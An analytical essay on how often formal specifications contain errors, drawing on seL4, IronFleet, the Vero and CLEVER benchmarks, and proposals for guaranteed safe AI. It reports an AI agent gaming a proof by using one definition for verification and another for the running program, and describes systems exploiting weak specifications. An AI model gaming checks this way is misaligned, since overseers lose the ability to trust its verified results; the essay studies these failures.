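Some clauses match a spreadsheet formula almost exactly. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, print a small Dafny program that adds up the whole numbers from 0 to n. Its specification has two clauses, an assumption about the input and a requirement on the result s:

```
requires n >= 0
ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
```

A spreadsheet user with n in cell B1 would write the second clause as `=B1*(B1+1)/2`, and could make the same mistakes, such as leaving out the parentheses. There is little reason to expect different error rates from someone who knows both notations.

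Other clauses are much bigger. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,705 Lean specifications for 43 software projects to test whether AI agents can write programs and prove them correct. Two of them are about a function that decodes Base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. One requires the function to treat the equals sign as padding, and contains a single condition. The other lists the ranges of characters that the function must reject, which takes eight comparisons and a conclusion. Each counts as one specification, although the second is nine times as large when measured by conditions.

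A temporal logic formula is further still from a line of code. The correct answer to the survey question about a red light that is on in exactly one state was:

`(not Red) until (Red and next (always not Red))`

It has six operators, so if people got 2% to 5% of operators wrong, independently, they would get 11% to 26% of such formulas wrong. The researchers in the survey got 28% of their formulas wrong, so an operator seems closer to a line of code than a whole formula does. The comparison is loose, because Greenman and colleagues picked sentences that people tend to misunderstand.

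### Forecasts for three specifications

That formula is the smallest of three examples. Replacing "Red" with "at the charger" turns it into a task for a learning agent, which must be at the charger in exactly one state.

The second example should be a set of safety rules. For a self-driving car, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) suggests a "rulebook", a ranked collection of rules that can each use a different notation, but it doesn't give a number of rules. One of the projects in Vero, verdict, has 119 specifications for software that checks digital certificates. These are security rules rather than driving rules, but the arithmetic would be the same for a car with 119 rules of similar difficulty.

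The largest example is the abstract specification of seL4, which describes what each operation of the kernel must do. It had about 4,900 lines when the developers finished their main proof in 2009.

The table gives the expected number of errors in each:

| Borrowed rate | Charger task, 1 formula | Certificate rules, 119 | seL4, 4,900 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a line of code or a spreadsheet formula, 2% to 5% | 0.02 to 0.05 | 2.4 to 6 | 98 to 245 |
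| Formulas in the 50 audited workbooks, 0.87% to 1.79% | 0.01 to 0.02 | 1 to 2 | 43 to 88 |
| Delivered code, 1.05 to 7.5 defects per 1,000 lines | under 0.01 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 5 to 37 |
| Statements in logic | 0.28 (researchers writing LTL) | 17 (Formal Conjectures, 14%) | no matching unit |

For seL4, the highest forecast is nearly 50 times the lowest, mostly because the rows describe different stages of work. The first row is for a draft that only its author has checked. The third is for code that has been through compilers, reviews and tests, so it doesn't apply to a specification that has had none of these.

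seL4 is a rare case where a forecast can be compared with a result. While proving that a more detailed design matched the abstract specification, the team made about 300 changes to the specification and 200 to the design. About half of the changes related to bugs, and the rest made the proof easier. If that proportion was the same for both documents, the specification had about 150 bug fixes, or 3.1 per 100 lines, which is near the middle of the forecast range of 98 to 245 fixes.

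The match could be partly coincidence. One bug may have needed several changes, and 4,900 lines is the size of the finished specification. Many of the bugs were also flaws in the kernel's design, which the specification described accurately. But the project lets us compare a specification with code from the same team. Early use and the later proof uncovered 160 defects in 8,700 lines of C, or 1.8 per 100, so the specification seems to have had somewhat more bugs per line than the code. It helped the programmers that they worked from a precise design that had already passed its own proof.

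The known result for the certificate rules is lower. Ye and colleagues' agents drafted the specifications and people reviewed them. Other agents then looked for defects, and the researchers accepted a finding only with formal evidence that a specification was impossible to satisfy, conflicted with another one or was false for the reference program. In verdict, they found a contradiction between the two Base64 rules that manual review had missed. The second rule rejects a range that includes the equals sign, so no program could obey both.

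Ye and colleagues found 38 such defects in the 2,705 specifications, or 1.4%. At that rate, 119 rules would have 1.7 defects, a tenth of the forecast from Formal Conjectures. Two agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex, did most of the searching. Claude found 33 of the defects and Codex found 30, with 25 in common, so Codex found about three quarters of Claude's. If the two had searched independently, Codex would have found about three quarters of all the defects too. The total would then be about 40, and the two agents would have missed about two.

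That estimate is too optimistic because both agents were looking for the same kind of defect. A specification that leaves out a requirement is usually satisfiable and true of the reference program, so this method can't expose the omission. Ye and colleagues also left out some projects that they couldn't bring up to standard, which probably lowered the rate.

Breen and colleagues found a higher rate with a different search, in which a language model compared 250 Dafny specifications with the original English problems. It flagged 14 (5.6%) that needed a change in meaning. Including the 14% for Formal Conjectures and the 50% for CLEVER, the error rates per specification range from 1.4% to 50%. The lowest rate comes from a search that could not detect missing requirements.

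### Why a specification might have more errors than code

There is good evidence that unfamiliar notation causes errors. In CLEVER, 48 of the 80 faulty references had problems with Lean's notation, such as "and" binding more tightly than "iff". A programmer can make the same kind of mistake in Python, but would have had more practice and would often see a wrong result on the first run.

That points to another reason, the lack of feedback from running anything. By Humphrey's rule of thumb, compiling removes half of a program's defects and unit testing removes half of the rest. A specification author with a syntax checker but no tests would therefore be left with about twice as many errors as a programmer who started with the same number. The closest measured case is the roughly tenfold gap between CLEVER and VERINA when automated provers searched both for errors. Most CLEVER specifications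 never had a program to run, but most of those in that search did, so the gap is only suggestive.

Omissions made up more than half of the errors in the wall experiments, and a tool that checks only the specification can't detect that something is missing. Breen and colleagues' benchmark shows how many programs an omission can affect. AI agents had written 127 programs for easy or medium-difficulty problems and proved them correct. When Breen and colleagues ran these programs on the tests from the original programming contests, only 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer.

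The contests limited running time and memory, but the specifications generally did not. Slow translation from Dafny to Python caused some of the failures, and Breen and colleagues knew that their specifications covered only correct results. Still, anyone who had wanted a usable program would have found the same requirement missing from nearly every specification, which an error rate per clause would not have predicted.

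### Why it might have fewer

Specifications are often short, and a 20-clause specification has fewer places for an error than a workbook with 1,294 formulas. In Wool's first firewall study, the rule sets with the fewest errors were all among the simplest. Shortness reduces the number of errors but not necessarily the rate per element. People got many of the LTL formulas in the surveys wrong even though the formulas were very short.

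People who write specifications also tend to be skilled. In the LTL surveys, students got 47% of formulas wrong and researchers 28%, a ratio of 1.7, which is close to the two-to-one ratio that Panko reports for experience in general. So someone with the researchers' training might have half the error rate measured on students, but should not expect to do much better than that.

Trying to prove something about a specification can remove errors that a reader would miss. Evidence includes the about 150 bug fixes in seL4's specification, the Base64 conflict, and the CLEVER audit, in which proof attempts exposed 44 of the 81 faulty entries. However, the audit also showed that proof attempts are better at exposing specifications that require too much than those that require too little.

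Repairs made after a proof attempt can also be wrong. Seven specifications in another Vero project were false because they lacked a condition, such as that two lists have the same length. Ye and colleagues first drafted an unsound repair for four of them, which the second agent caught, and then proved that all seven repaired specifications were true of the reference program.

### Specification faults that survived a proof

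Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems whose developers had already proved them correct: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several computers that have to keep their data consistent. In more than eight months, the researchers found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Bugs |
|---|---|
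| Unverified code connecting the system to the network, disk and memory | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |

They found none in the protocols that coordinate the computers. The developers had verified these protocols, which are the hardest part to get right, so verification seems to have worked where they applied it.

One of the two specification faults is the gap in IronFleet's specification, which did not require servers to recognize repeated requests. If a client asks a server to add 1 to a counter and the reply gets lost, the client will send the request again, and the server should not add 1 twice. IronFleet did recognize repeated requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to switch this feature off, the program still passed verification.

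IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap. They understood the property they had proved as not including protection against repeats, which the application running on top could provide, and they added a comment to the code to make this clear. Fonseca and colleagues still count the gap as a bug because applications generally expect this protection and would give wrong results without it. They add that they did not notice at first that it was missing. The two sides agree on what the specification requires but disagree about what its readers may assume, which a proof cannot settle.

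The other fault was in a test program for Chapar, in which one user uploads a photo and then a post announcing it. A second user who can see the post should also be able to see the photo. The program was meant to check that the photo was not empty, but its author typed `post` instead of `photo`. The program runs this check only after finding the word "Uploaded" in the post, so the check could never fail.

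Neither fault had made a running system give wrong results, but either would have let a faulty system pass. Two faults in three systems can't give an error rate, since the study did not count the clauses in the specifications.

Fonseca and colleagues also built a tool that looks for missing requirements by disabling pieces of code at random and running the verifier again. If the program still passes, the specification may not require whatever the disabled code did. On three functions in IronFleet, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to produce a version that passed without protection against repeats. The tool can only find a requirement missing from the specification if the programmer implemented it.

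The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in its verified code since 2009, in more than 15 years of use. This is strong evidence that the code follows the specification. The specification could still contain the 5 to 37 remaining errors forecast for it, because code that follows a wrong specification has no functional correctness defect. The developers run tests to confirm that the kernel behaves as they intended, and they warn that users may expect things the proofs don't cover.

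### When a system optimizes against its specification

Only 23 of the 117 errors (20%) in the study of 25 workbooks changed a result by 10% or more, and nobody recorded whether any of the errors changed a decision. A spreadsheet also doesn't check itself for errors, so a formula that is wrong only for negative inputs does no harm until somebody enters one.

This is different for a system that searches for the best way to satisfy a specification. Suppose the robot earns a reward for each delivery and has to obey the faulty rule `open implies still`, which covers only the first state. A robot that ignores doors when it plans its route would break the intended rule only occasionally. With the same error in the specification, a robot that compares many routes will find that the rule allows it to drive through an open doorway, that this saves 20 seconds, and that doing it on every trip earns more.

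A real example comes from a Vero project that assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Its reference program uses an efficient but complicated method that takes 409 lines. Three of the four AI configurations replaced it with 164 lines that try every possible assignment. With 20 workers and 20 jobs there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments, which would take 77 years to try at a billion per second. The specification didn't limit the running time, and the slow program was easier to prove correct. Ye and colleagues don't regard this as cheating, since the program gives the right answers. They do regard it as cheating that an agent's submission for finding shortest paths used one definition for the proof and another for the running program. The definition used for the proof meant "the correct answer, if there is one", so the proof was trivial and did not apply to the program that ran.

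One reply is that many faults make a specification too strict rather than too weak. In both CLEVER and Formal Conjectures, about a fifth of the faulty statements were weaker than intended (17 of 81 and 3 of 14). A robot with an overly strict rule may fail to move, and its owner will notice and correct the rule.

This reply is weaker after a proof, because proof attempts remove more of the faults that make a specification too strict than of those that make it too weak. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the 81 faulty CLEVER entries, and the specification was too weak in 13 of those, or 38%. The specification was also too weak in both of the faults that Fonseca and colleagues found in finished systems. An overly strict specification can also be unsafe, since a car that must never leave its lane can't swerve around a pedestrian.

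### How proposals for guaranteed safe AI treat specification errors

Specification errors matter a great deal for what Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI. This approach has three parts: a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI system will meet the specification in the modeled world or puts an upper bound on the probability that it won't.

Dalrymple and colleagues recognize the problem. They point out that a measure that normally tracks harm can stop doing so once a system optimizes for it (a case of Goodhart's law), so a specification for a capable system may have to be "highly accurate". They don't estimate how accurate authors are likely to be, but they propose several ways to reduce the risk:

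- Write conservative rules that are stricter than safety requires, for instance that the system has no incentive to influence the outside world.
- Specify the behaviour of the whole system. It is easier to define a collision than to define correct recognition of every object a car's camera might see.
- Use several candidate specifications, or a probability distribution over them.
- Require something that the system can achieve completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further.
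- Start with narrow tasks, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens.
- Have AI systems propose specifications, criticize them and find cases where two candidates differ.

The fourth idea helps less if the system also has another goal. A robot that has fully satisfied its door rule will still try to make more deliveries, using whatever the rule allows. The fifth idea keeps the specification short, but somebody still has to list the pathogens and may leave one out. The last idea has the best evidence, because the CLEVER audit worked in much the same way and the benchmark's team accepted every fault it reported.

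A basic objection is that the guarantee can never be more reliable than the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues do a similar calculation for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Let q be the probability that the specification permits serious harm that the system would then cause. If the two kinds of error are independent, the chance of avoiding both is at least:

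(1 − q) × (1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million and there are 1,000 steps, the second factor is 99.9%. If q is 10%, the product is about 90%, and almost all of the remaining risk comes from the specification. A distribution over specifications could account for some of this risk, but only if at least one candidate contains the requirement that the others lack.

Breen and colleagues also warn that verified code in general can create misplaced confidence when the specification is incomplete or doesn't match what the user wants. This risk is greater when the specification relies on a concept like harm. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm is a vague concept, and that a rule against harmful advice from a chatbot would need a very detailed model of the world.

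Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most approaches to AI safety need a formal specification, or at least a formal statement of what the system should optimize, so the difficulty is not unique to theirs. This is partly fair, because reward functions are specifications too, and researchers who tried to write one for a simple known goal failed about half the time. But people who test or monitor a system can sometimes recognize a bad result that nobody thought to write down, while a verifier checks only what is in the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves recommend using tests alongside proofs, monitoring the system while it runs and keeping a trustworthy backup.

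More recent work has concentrated on the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn to predict their environment and also build a simplified symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. Such an agent could detect and correct its own departures from a specification. But if the specification has no clause about the horn, an agent that never sounds it still complies with the specification.

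### Whether AI authors make human error rates obsolete

If AI systems write the specifications, error rates measured on students and IBM employees in the 1980s may no longer matter. In the CLEVER audit, Claude judged 2.5% of its own specifications not valid, while half of the human-written references were faulty. That comparison has weaknesses, but the gap is large enough that an author who relies on an AI system should not use the human rates for writing clauses. However, rates for AI systems may change with every new model, whereas the human rates have stayed much the same for decades.

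People still have to decide whether the result is what they wanted, so human error rates for that job remain relevant. Suppose an AI system writes 100 specifications, 2.5% of them are wrong, and a reviewer finds 60% of the errors, the average in the spreadsheet inspection experiments. On average, one wrong specification would remain, and the chance that none remained would be about 37%. The reviewer might do worse than 60%. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, people asked whether a specification guaranteed a win were right only 45% of the time, and they leaned towards approving it.

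A second AI system could do some of the reviewing, but both systems may miss the same error. GPT-5.4, for example, repeated a mistake from one of the CLEVER references. Neither can reliably supply a requirement that the person requesting the specification forgot to mention.
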